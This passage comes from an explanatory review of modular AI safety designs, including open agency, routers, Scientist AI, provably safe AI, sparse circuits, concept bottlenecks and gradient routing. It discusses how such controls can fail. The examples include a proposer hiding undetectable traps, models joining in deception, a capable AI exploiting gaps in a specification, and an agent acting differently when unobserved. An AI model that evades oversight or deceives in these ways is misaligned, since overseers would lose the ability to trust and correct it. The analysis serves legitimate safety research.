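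The second half of the dilemma depends on Soares's expectation that a capable enough system will suddenly become good at many new things, while the good behaviour its developers trained into it fails to carry over. If that happened inside a service, engineers would be relying on the service's boundary to contain something more capable than themselves. Soares also doubts there is time for the plan. Even if people with safe services could eventually prevent a catastrophe, he expects other developers' undivided systems to cause one first. A better interface wouldn't resolve that objection, because it concerns people who don't use the design.

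### Proposers, critics and implementers

Drexler's next design doesn't need weak parts. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), describes how an organisation of AI systems could take on a large job, such as building a factory:

1. People write the goal, with a budget and a deadline, as a prompt for several generative models, which return different plans.
2. Other models criticise and compare the plans.
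3. People choose a plan, using the criticisms.
4. Agents with specialised tasks carry the plan out in small steps.
5. Separate monitors check the results, and people revise the plan if necessary.

The parts exchange plans, criticisms and progress reports. A plan has to be clear enough for the implementers to act on, and Drexler expects that people will often be able to read it too. People can reject any plan that is poorly explained. Inside a single agent, the plan may exist only as activations. The division also limits what each part can achieve by misbehaving, since a model that writes a dishonest plan can neither select it nor carry it out. Drexler concludes that imperfectly aligned models could still do consequential work, because this arrangement makes their failures less catastrophic.

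He adds that the design describes roles, not the systems that fill them. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. This answers the first half of Soares's dilemma, but the second half still applies because a model as capable as the one Soares fears could fill one of the roles.

Drexler's follow-up, *Role Architectures* (2023), responds by narrowing what alignment has to achieve. A public chatbot has to behave well whatever anyone types, whereas a critic of factory plans receives a known kind of input, has few possible actions and starts each task with no memory of the last, so developers need it to behave well only in that role. How far this helps depends on what the role produces. A critic that can only rank ten plans can do little damage. But if a proposer hides a trap that no person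 or critic can spot, people will approve the plan and well-behaved implementers will carry it out. Soares's dilemma therefore matters most for the parts whose output nobody else can evaluate.

*Role Architectures* argues that dividing work among roles costs very little when one model can fill them all, because similar roles may need only different prompts, and cross-checks use computer time instead of salaries. Drexler also argues that the "bitter lesson" of machine learning, that simple systems have repeatedly outperformed complex ones, applies to how developers build and train models, not to how people organise their use. He notes that a universal model does not imply a universal prompt. This is a fair defence of dividing the workflow, but it does not support designs that also divide the network or its training, and it does not establish how much the division reduces performance.

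However, Drexler's design also calls for "diverse, independent" evaluation, and one model prompted to play several roles provides neither diversity nor independence. Even Kohli's nine judges, from seven model families, were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

A reader of Drexler's post raised a different problem, about how much control people get from choosing a plan. Picking one of *N* proposals conveys

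$$\log_2 N$$

bits of information about what the chooser wants. Even a choice among four billion proposals conveys only about 32 bits, or four bytes, while the plan for an advanced task contains at least thousands of bytes. A choice among ten factory plans conveys 3.3 bits. Almost everything in the chosen plan therefore comes from the models. The reader suggested that people should instead compare pairs of plans and feed each verdict back to the proposers, so that every comparison adds up to one bit.

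Choosing among plans can still be useful despite this calculation. One bit is enough to reject a plan that would poison a river, and for safety a veto may matter more than control over details. But a veto helps only if someone notices the danger and at least one other plan is acceptable. Choosing also can't remove a flaw that all the proposers share.

Roman Leventov made the most general objection in a comment on Drexler's post. He points out that Drexler compares a well-designed organisation with a badly designed single agent. Engineers could also give a single agent a budget and a deadline, and require it to write out its plans. Systems with many parts don't automatically accept new goals either. Outsiders find it notoriously hard to redirect corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies, for example. Corporations made up of good people can also do harm. Leventov concludes that researchers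 must demonstrate each good property for a particular architecture rather than infer it from the number of parts. He would also examine a planner's activations for signs of deception, because a readable plan may not reveal why the model wrote it.

Another reader in the same discussion defended the design, arguing that a dishonest answer will conflict with other models' answers and leave a record, so people will stop using the dishonest model. That is true only if the other models don't share the error or join in the deception. Garby and colleagues came closer to what Leventov asks for when they proved a security property of one interpreter. Nobody has proved anything comparable about Drexler's organisation as a whole, and a general description of roles is too imprecise to support a proof.

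Drexler's 2023 account of language models is also dated. He described them as having no goals of their own and, by default, no lasting memory, though he warned that further training could give them preferences and that developers could easily add memory. Developers now commonly run language models as agents that use tools to pursue long tasks. They also often assign models to roles, which was part of Drexler's design. The teams that Shen and colleagues studied had roles too, and some behaved worse than single agents. Those teams lacked most of Drexler's other safeguards, including human choice between rival plans, so the result is evidence against relying on roles alone but does not test the full design.

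### Judges and routers

A narrower way to divide roles is to send each request to whichever existing model handles it best. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer et al., 2025) calls this *expert orchestration*. *Judges* are models or other systems that each evaluate one quality, such as factual accuracy, legality or bias, across many language models. A *router* uses their evaluations and the user's preferences to choose which model answers. A legal question might go to a model trained on recent case law. For a large request, one model could plan, another could review the plan, and several specialists could carry it out.

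Some routers choose before any model has answered. They predict each model's quality and cost from the request alone. In a simple version, the router sends request *x* to the model *m* with the highest value of

$$\hat q_m(x)-\lambda\,\hat c_m(x),$$

where $\hat q$ is predicted quality, $\hat c$ is predicted cost and λ expresses how much the user minds paying. Other routers wait for answers. A *cascade* tries one model at a time and stops at the first answer that a judge scores above a threshold. Quirke and colleagues report that one cascade, FrugalGPT, cut costs by a factor of up to 2.4 at similar quality.

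Their safety argument is that specialists are easier to test because they face a narrower range of inputs and have clearer standards of success. Users can also replace an untrustworthy model without disturbing the others, and no single model controls a whole task. Users can inspect requests, answers and scores, but the models and the judges can remain entirely opaque. The framework deliberately selects models by "what models do well rather than how they work internally". All its evidence is therefore behavioural and subject to the limits of testing.

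Choosing among many models adds a statistical problem, because the model with the best test score may have been lucky. Quirke and colleagues envisage a choice among thousands. Suppose that 1,000 models all answer correctly 90% of the time and that a judge scores each on 100 questions. There is an 86% chance that at least one of them gets 98 or more right by luck. A router that relies on the scores will favour this model, and users will expect an error rate of 2% or less when the true rate is 10%. Testing the model on new questions would reveal the mistake, but only if the judge scores the answers correctly. Experiments with routers found that a cascade's quality depends heavily on the quality of its judge.

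The paper also cites Condorcet's theorem to support using panels of judges, but it does not show that the judges would be independent, as the theorem requires. It concedes that many specialists will be adapted copies of the same large models, which makes shared faults likely.

Six of the paper's ten authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company that builds routers, and one of the six helped write the benchmark behind some of the paper's evidence. These ties are a reason to test the argument independently, though not to dismiss it, especially the claim that companies offering orchestration have incentives "naturally aligned with safety". Quirke and colleagues themselves mention the worry that orchestration could become centralised. If most requests passed through one company's router, a fault or biased preference in that router would affect all its users.

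The proposal for expert orchestration is a position paper built around routing, a technique that already works. Its evidence for routing covers quality and cost, but doesn't show that a routed system causes fewer serious failures. The open problems it lists include how to judge a new model with little track record and how to combine judges that measure different things.

### Cognitive emulation

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI company Conjecture, proposes restricting how a system's components work, whereas a router can send tasks to any model, however strange its workings. Conjecture wants a system that plays chess well to do so for the same reasons that people do, but it doesn't plan to simulate brain cells. A component may use a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it reproduces the steps of human reasoning and has no unexplained side effects.

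Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody knows how. It proposes building larger abilities out of simpler systems, using as little Magic as possible and recording where it is used. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, which normally prevents unsafe use of memory but lets programmers mark a section of code as exempt. The record shows auditors where to look, but it doesn't explain how the Magic works, and a component that contains a language model would still have a lot of it.

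Conjecture hopes this will make it possible to limit capability. If designers understand how the parts produce an ability, they should be able to predict what the whole system can do and keep it within the human range. Laws and institutions already cope, more or less, with beings in that range. The proposal's test of success is that engineers should be able to substitute these systems for the people in any safe arrangement without drastically changing how the arrangement behaves.

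One system of human ability may fit this description even if a million fast copies of it don't. Courts and employers have no experience of a workforce that can double overnight, so limits on each system's intelligence would have to be combined with limits on its speed and the number of copies. Conjecture also doesn't claim to have solved misuse, and says that a malicious or negligent user could still cause disaster.

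The proposal is hard to assess mainly because it lacks technical detail. Conjecture said that it was withholding most of the details because other developers were racing to build powerful AI. The 2023 document therefore doesn't specify what the components are, what passes between them or how anyone would measure whether a system reasons as people do. Without a specification, no one can provide the evidence about a particular architecture that Leventov demands. Secrecy may have been prudent, but it leaves outsiders with no grounds for trusting the safety claim.

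An undated page on Conjecture's website, also called *Cognitive Emulation*, describes a more practical version, which trains language models for specific, predictable tasks, uses them sparingly and automates real workflows. This is modular engineering, similar to the hospital assistant. It falls well short of emulating human thought, and its safety comes more from the narrow tasks than from any resemblance to people.

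### Language apart from knowledge

Dietterich (2024), in *What's Wrong with Large Language Models*, draws the boundaries between modules according to mental functions. He thinks the basic mistake is to use a language model as a store of knowledge when it is only a statistical model of one. He illustrates the difference with a table of four company executives, three in California and one in Oregon. Someone asks which state a fifth executive, Karen Lynch, works in. The correct answer, Rhode Island, is not in the table. A database returns no answer, while a statistical model of the table gives a 75% probability that she works in California.

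His alternative has separate modules for language, common sense, factual knowledge, memory of past events, planning and formal reasoning. Another module keeps a *situation model*, a record of what each party to a conversation believes and wants. A supervising module coordinates the rest and checks whether a proposed reply is ethically and socially acceptable.

Dietterich gives the most detail about factual knowledge, which he would store in a *knowledge graph*, a network of statements such as "KTNV-TV is affiliated with ABC". The language module queries and updates the graph. An auditor can read an entry, trace it to a source and correct it without retraining anything. Dietterich expects such a system to be consistent, easy to update and free of hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. The claim about hallucinations is too strong if the language module remains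 a neural network, since it could still misread an entry or add something the graph doesn't contain.

Dietterich also proposes training the language module and the graph together, end to end, which puts the division between them at risk. Such training doesn't force the language module to leave facts to the graph, so the module might keep many of them in its own weights, or learn to use some graph entries in ways their wording doesn't suggest. Subramanian and colleagues found that modules trained only on final answers did little of what their labels described. Developers could test for the same problem here by changing an entry and seeing whether the system's answers change with it.

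In his slides, Dietterich acknowledges gaps in the design. Triples of the form "A owns B" are poorly suited to expressing general rules, the side effects of an action or a process such as a battery running down. The design also assumes a single true account of the world, although people disagree and evidence is often inconclusive. Dietterich suggests attaching an argument to each statement or building several coherent accounts. He gives no design for the supervising module, which has the least clearly defined function and is responsible for much of the system's safety.

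Much of Dietterich's case against language models is now out of date. He cited a 40% hallucination rate for GPT-4 on adversarial questions, and experiments in which models of that period failed at simple planning puzzles. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 independently rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program, a task that would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The older results therefore no longer show that developers need a separate planner. Dietterich's argument from auditing has held up better, because an auditor can look up and correct an entry in a graph however accurate the surrounding model is. He presented the design as a research agenda with "many, many details to be worked out", not as an existing system.

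### Weighing hypotheses before acting

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes separating an AI's beliefs about the world from its decisions to act on them. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), he worries that AI may be confidently wrong. Ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation of the data even when many others fit equally well, and one of those others may be right about a danger.

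His *Scientist AI* would instead keep a probability for every plausible explanation, or hypothesis. Before it sees any data, a hypothesis *H* that takes *L* bits to describe has a probability proportional to 2^(−L), so one that needs ten more bits starts out 1,024 times less likely. Data *D* then change the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$P(H\mid D)\propto P(D\mid H)\,P(H).$$

When someone proposes an action *a* in a context *c*, the system searches for a hypothesis that is both plausible and alarming. It rejects the action if, for any *H*,

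$$P(H,\text{harm}\mid a,c,D)>\tau,$$

where τ is a threshold that people set in advance.

Suppose the data leave two theories about a drug: one with a 95% probability, which implies that the drug is harmless, and one with a 5% probability, which implies that it kills one patient in five. A system that kept only the likelier theory would approve the drug. Bengio's system would multiply 0.05 by 0.2 to get a 0.01 probability of death, and would reject the drug if the threshold τ were 0.001.

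The rule gives a guarantee if the true hypothesis *H\** is among those the system considers. If the proposed action itself doesn't change the probability of *H\**, any action that passes satisfies

$$P(\text{harm}\mid H^*,a,c)\le\frac{\tau}{P(H^*\mid D)}.$$

If τ is 0.001 and the true hypothesis has a probability of 5%, an approved action carries a risk of at most 2%. Lowering τ reduces the risk but lets more far-fetched theories block useful actions.

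No computer can evaluate every hypothesis, so Bengio proposes training a large neural network to estimate the probabilities. If the network gives a false theory too much probability, the system is only too cautious. The dangerous error is a *missing mode*, a plausible hypothesis to which the network gives almost no probability. If it gave the second theory about the drug a probability of 0.0001, the product would be 0.00002 and the drug would pass. Sampling hypotheses from the network would rarely reveal the error, because the missing one would rarely appear.

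Bengio suggests training the network to explore unlikely hypotheses and to consider every theory in the scientific literature. Published theories would start with an advantage, since the system can describe them briefly by citing them. At best, the system would overlook only dangers that people have overlooked too. He also wants training to favour hypotheses that people can read. Unlike the explanations Rudin criticises, these would be the theories the system uses, but only if the network's predictions of harm follow from them. The network that estimates the probabilities would remain opaque.

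In Bengio's arrangement, the same network would both suggest actions and reject dangerous ones, so the guard isn't a separate module with its own weights. One advantage over two unrelated networks is that the planner can't deliberately exploit a theory that the guard lacks if the planner lacks it too. The planner could still cause harm by accident, and the guard would fail to stop this harm because it lacks the theory too.

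"Harm" also needs a definition. Bengio would have the system consider every plausible interpretation of the word in human culture, guided by documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He would not ask people to label examples, because a network could fit the labels too narrowly. The design was a research plan when he published it, and its main unsolved problem was how to estimate the probabilities efficiently. His guarantee becomes exact only as computing power and training methods improve, and he doesn't specify in the design how much computing power is enough for a system that people would rely on.

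### Proving safety inside a world model

Bengio mentions that his collaborator David Dalrymple is exploring a stronger option, proving that no alarming hypothesis exists. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple wrote with colleagues, places both men's work in one family of approaches. Each approach has a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification.

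Dalrymple first described his version under the name davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). According to a summary quoted in *Gaia Network*, developers would use AI systems somewhat short of AGI to build a detailed simulation of the world. They would then train another AI inside it and prove that this AI respects people's broad preferences and avoids catastrophe. According to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), the plan assumes that reverse-engineering an arbitrary network isn't feasible and that building an understandable world model would be easier. The acting network can therefore remain opaque, while people can inspect the world model and the specification. The verifier checks proposed actions and returns a proof or a counterexample.

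The proof may take the form of a *certificate*, an object that is hard to find but much easier to check. Suppose a neural network controls a power grid, and let *V* be a function that gives every state of the grid a number. The function must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not be expected to rise from one moment to the next:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x_{t+1})\mid x_t]\le V(x_t).$$

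If all three conditions hold, the probability that the grid ever reaches an unsafe state is at most $V(x_0)$, the value of *V* at the start. With a starting value of 0.001, the risk is at most one in a thousand for as long as the conditions hold. This bound also covers situations that no tester has tried, so it is the kind of evidence that premise 1 requires. Another neural network can search for *V*, and a small program can check the result, so nobody has to trust that network.

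The evidence covers the grid only as the world model describes it. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* includes an objection about *zero-days*, flaws in software that its makers don't yet know about. If an AI could exploit one, the proof would hold only if the world model included it. The objector asks whether the model must include every zero-day or whether engineers must first verify all the hardware and software, and doubts that either would be as cheap as the plan suggests. Dalrymple had thought the whole project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Mars Polar Lander had a similar problem, because engineers knew about the false signals but the software specification left them out.

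Dalrymple has also replied to Soares's dilemma. He accepts that one stage of his design would contain an AI as capable as the one Soares worries about, and he relies on specifications and proofs to direct it. He doesn't mind being accused of avoiding the central problem, if that problem is building a system that humanity could defer to forever. He regards his design as a compromise for a period when researchers have too little time for anything more ambitious. His reply makes the design's safety depend on the specification, because a capable AI that searches for the best plan the proof allows will find any gap that people left in the specification.

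The British research funding agency ARIA took up the approach in 2024 in its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could control things such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and so to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks it. An earlier version of the programme's thesis, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, also allowed estimates like Bengio's, which become exact only in the limit.

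The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He had planned to pay a team to develop AI that could use the programme's mathematical tools, but now expected the leading companies to produce such AI anyway. ARIA cancelled that part and, as Ammann reports, moved its £18 million to the tools. It later dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and put cybersecurity first. One reason, according to the programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, is that companies had made powerful and potentially dangerous models openly available, which ARIA had originally hoped to avoid. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

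As of May 2026, Nora Ammann directs the programme, Dalrymple advises it, and it is due to end in late 2027. Its tools are meant to help large numbers of AI agents write software and prove that it is correct. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In an earlier American military programme, verified software, including an operating-system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. Each proof took a great deal of human effort, and ARIA hopes that AI can do most of this work.

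This goal is more achievable than the original one. Engineers would verify the software that an AI writes, and would no longer need a proof about the AI or a model of the whole world. The zero-day objection is also somewhat weaker, because verifying software is one way to remove zero-days. But the new goal offers little protection against an AI that acts directly, by persuading people or running an organisation, since no proof about a firewall covers such actions. Ammann also warns that as machines take over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and check. The programme is funding work on tools to help them find hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

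## Building modules into a neural network

Drexler, Bengio and Dalrymple all leave at least one large neural network opaque and rely on the system around it. Other researchers keep a single network but constrain its training so that particular parts have known functions. An engineer might then identify the concepts behind an answer, or delete what the network learned about viruses. The methods range from encouraging neurons to form groups, without specifying what each group does, to training each part separately on its own data.

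### Whether modules form unaided

If ordinary training already produced modules, engineers would only have to find them. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for them in networks that classify images. They treated the neurons as points and the size of each weight as the strength of a link between two points. An algorithm then divided the neurons into 12 groups, $X_1$ to $X_{12}$, looking for a division that makes this sum small:

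$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{W(X_i,\overline{X_i})}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

The numerator is the total strength of the links that leave a group, and the denominator adds up the link strengths of all the neurons in the group. Each term is therefore the share of a group's link strength that leads outside it, so a low sum means the network is close to what Simon called nearly decomposable. Before training, fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of an average group's link strength led outside it.

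Training usually lowered the score. A few large weights could lower it by chance, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the results. Six well-known photo classifiers formed clearer groups than 99% of their shuffled versions. Smaller networks gave mixed results. Fully connected ones usually formed clearer groups than their shuffled versions if trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, but a mid-sized image network usually did not.

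The task also affects how clearly a network's neurons form groups. Some networks had to add two digits shown side by side, which lets separate neurons handle each half of the picture. Relative to their shuffled versions, these networks had clearer groups than networks that saw the same digit twice. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that training on random data that a network could not learn produced no extra clustering, and concludes that modularity is a by-product of learning.

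However, the score depends only on the weights. A well-separated group may have no identifiable function, and even the best groups in these networks had many links to the rest. Filan and colleagues therefore tried rewarding separation during training. They added a penalty based on eigenvalues, which are small when a network nearly divides into a few separate groups. In networks with three layers of 64 neurons, trained to recognise tiny images of digits, the penalty produced clearer groups and reduced accuracy only slightly. Calculating eigenvalues for large networks takes a lot of computation, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

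### What the experts in a language model learn

A mixture of experts already has visible groups of neurons, but ordinary training doesn't make them specialise in useful subjects. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports that the experts in standard models specialise mainly in low-level features of syntax, so a hospital can't keep only the "medical" experts. Developers usually encourage the router to use all the experts about equally, but this doesn't ensure that they specialise (*Routing in Gradient Space*, 2026, is subtitled "Balanced Usage Is Not Expert Specialization"). Eight experts could each do an equal share of the same kind of work.

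Words in one document usually concern one subject, so during training EMO makes the router choose experts for all of a document's tokens from the same pool. The documents don't need subject labels. The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near full performance* explains that the model picks the pool by averaging the router's scores for each expert over the document and keeping the highest-scoring experts.

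Wang and colleagues trained a model that has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Its experts specialise by domain, such as mathematics or biomedicine. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the experts for a given task, performance fell by about 1%, and with an eighth of them it fell by about 3%. This shows that a small change in training can make experts correspond to subjects people recognise. But people still have to find out which experts handle which subject, and the discarded experts may have held something relevant to that subject.

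### Removing most of the connections

Even a group of neurons with a recognisable subject is hard to understand if each neuron has thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which almost all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every layer and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread one concept over many other neurons.

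The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers then set them 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while the rest of the network stayed frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

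The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another detects the type of mark. Later in the network, an attention head, a component that retrieves information from earlier text, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and their test confirmed this. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This is a small example of the evidence that premise 1 requires, because understanding the mechanism allowed the researchers to predict a failure before any test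 had revealed it.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a readable, weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of equal ability. Better software could reduce the gap, but they think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

For a network of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, since training can choose from more possible connections. But the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also examined only three circuits closely, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

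The circuits also connect to the rest of the network. The quotation task uses only nine of the 41 connections that its circuit's main components have. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in a dense model. It also warns that a single weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

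Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string, and a bridge translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. They propose trying this on narrow but important behaviour such as deception. The dense model would remain a monolith, and auditors would again have to ask how faithfully the more readable sparse model matches it.

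### Making answers depend on named concepts

Weight sparsity leaves people to work out what each neuron does, whereas a *concept bottleneck* is a layer of neurons whose meanings people choose in advance. In the original design, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network first scores an input on concepts that people have named, then calculates its answer from those scores alone. A bird classifier might score "red feathers" and "hooked beak" before naming the species. If it scores the beak wrongly, a user can correct that score and get a new answer.

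Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built a version for sorting texts, such as restaurant reviews, into classes:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews.
2. A separate program scores how similar each training text is to each concept.
3. A correction step sets a concept's score to zero if the concept belongs to a different class from the text.
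4. A language model learns to reproduce these scores, with one neuron for each concept.
5. A final layer adds up the scores, with a weight for each concept, and chooses the class with the highest total.

Training also pushes most weights in the final layer towards zero, so that each class depends on few concepts. For a given text, the contribution of concept *j* to class *i* is exactly $W_{ij}a_j$, its weight times its score. This part of the explanation avoids the fidelity problem Rudin describes, because it is the model's own calculation. The language model that produces the scores is still opaque.

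On four public datasets, the bottleneck models were between 0.6 percentage points less accurate and 0.3 points more accurate than an ordinary version of the same small language model, RoBERTa. This fits Rudin's view that making a model interpretable need not make it less accurate, at least for classification. People rated how well concept neurons matched the texts that activated them most, and the average rating was 4.12 out of 5.

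Sun and colleagues also deleted the concept "overpriced", as a company might if it wanted to judge restaurants only by their food. This changed the verdict on 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. Another language model judged that 79% of these reviews complained about prices, so in the other 21% the neuron may have been responding to something besides its label.

This problem is called *leakage*. A concept score is a number with many possible values, so it can carry information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose a network has to distinguish two species of red bird and its only useful concept is "red feathers". It could learn to score one species 0.90 and the other 0.95. A person would read both scores as "red", while the final layer would use the difference to identify the species. The explanation would look complete but omit whatever the network had used to tell the birds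 apart.

The correction step in Sun and colleagues' method may encourage leakage. If a negative review praises the lobster, the step sets the target for "amazing flavors" to zero, even though the concept is present. The neurons therefore learn partly to predict the verdict, not just to detect their concepts. The step raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average, so leakage may partly explain why the method closely matches the ordinary model. The neurons still kept some of their intended meaning. When the researchers removed "overpriced" from one review that praised the lobster but complained about the price, the verdict became positive, and "amazing flavors" became one of the main reasons for it.

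Researchers have worked on leakage for years. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) cites a 2022 paper by Havasi and colleagues on addressing it and later work on measuring it. One remedy is to allow only yes-or-no scores, but 200 such scores can still carry 200 bits. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites a method for removing leakage from these "hard" bottlenecks, so limiting the scores has evidently not been enough. Another approach limits how many concepts may affect each answer.

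Li and Huai point out in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) that labelling concepts takes a great deal of expert work, and that methods which use a language model instead tend to ignore how uncertain its labels are. Their method measures this uncertainty and accounts for it in training.

A model that writes text needs far more concepts than anyone can list, so Sun and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 a second layer of unnamed neurons beside the concept layer. The model could then have used only the unnamed neurons. To discourage this, the researchers trained a small classifier to detect the concepts in the unnamed layer, and trained that layer so that the classifier would fail.

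This made the concept neurons much more useful as controls. On a dataset of encyclopedia topics, turning up the neuron for a topic produced text on that topic 76% of the time, compared with 21% without the extra training. But the text became less fluent on three of the four datasets, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when another language model can predict the text more easily. For restaurant reviews, perplexity rose from 6.6 to 13.0. Sun and colleagues consider such differences too small to matter.

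Being able to control a text's topic falls far short of explaining the text. The news model had only four named concepts (world, sport, business and technology), so nearly everything else about an article came from the unnamed neurons. The unnamed layer could also have encoded the concepts in a form that the simple linear classifier couldn't detect. The bottleneck is a real interface in classification, even if it leaks, but in text generation most of the information bypasses it.

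### Confining knowledge to chosen neurons

For some purposes, people don't need to follow a network's reasoning if they can remove a dangerous ability, but removing one after training rarely works. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current methods for making a trained model forget fail after a few steps of hostile retraining, because models aren't organised in a way that lets anyone cut an ability out.

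*Gradient routing*, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, organises the model during training. Normally, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing controls which examples can change which weights. In a simple form, example *z* changes weight $\theta_j$ by

$$-\eta\,m_j(z)\,\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial\theta_j},$$

where *L* is the error, η sets the size of the step and $m_j(z)$ is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. To confine virology to a chosen group of neurons, developers set *m* to zero everywhere else whenever the example is about viruses. After training, they delete the group.

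In a first demonstration, the researchers trained a small network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, routing the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A new network trained to redraw the pictures from only the second half could redraw 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

The method also works when the labels are incomplete. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one position in a language model's activations, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" ended up there too. The researchers call this *absorption*. Once the chosen neurons have learned something useful, they also help with related unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the other neurons to learn from.

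Cloud and colleagues tried a similar approach on behaviour. A simulated agent could walk to a diamond, which its trainers wanted, or to a ghost, which they didn't, but the trainers could only sometimes see which one it had reached. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to approach nearby ones when unobserved. Gradient routing trained separate parts of the network to seek diamonds and ghosts, and the researchers kept only the diamond-seeking part. This worked reasonably well even when the trainers could see just 1% of outcomes. The experiment used a grid of 25 squares, and the researchers note that an agent may not behave coherently after losing part of its network.

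In their largest test, they routed 20 words related to virology to chosen neurons in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the model's error on ordinary text even more than on biology text. The expected difference appeared only after a little retraining on ordinary text, and some on biology to see how easily the knowledge returned. The error then remained 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

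In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this damage by switching off the removable neurons on examples known to be harmless, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and confined biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. After they deleted these parts, the model was worse at biology than one that had never seen the biology articles. The model trained without those articles still picked up some biology from articles on medicine or chemistry, whereas in the other model absorption had moved some of this knowledge into the neurons that were deleted.

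An attacker needed about 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the lost knowledge, the same as for a model trained without any articles on biology or neighbouring subjects. Undoing a method applied after training took only 13 million tokens. Training required about 5% more computing power to reach the same performance on general subjects.

In a separate test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model and deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but all of these models are tiny.

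*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable parts and larger models. Its method, GRAM, adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. On text about viruses, the model uses its general neurons and the virology group, but training updates the virology group more often and sometimes freezes the general neurons. On ordinary text, training occasionally switches on a random group so that the model works well whichever groups are present later.

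A model with 800 million parameters, trained with GRAM, had separate groups of parameters for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a group removed the model's knowledge of that subject nearly as effectively as never training on it, and hardly affected general performance. A developer can switch each of the four groups on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. A company could offer virology to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else. When half the labels were missing, GRAM isolated the subjects better than leaving the labelled documents out of training did.

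Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind an unrestricted model on the deleted subject, but in absolute terms they were still better at that subject than smaller models. A deletion can therefore succeed by the relative measure and still leave a very large model with a dangerous ability.

The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help anyone do harm. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them. Shilov and colleagues also expect their method to be vulnerable to users who paste the missing information into a prompt.

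### Training the experts apart

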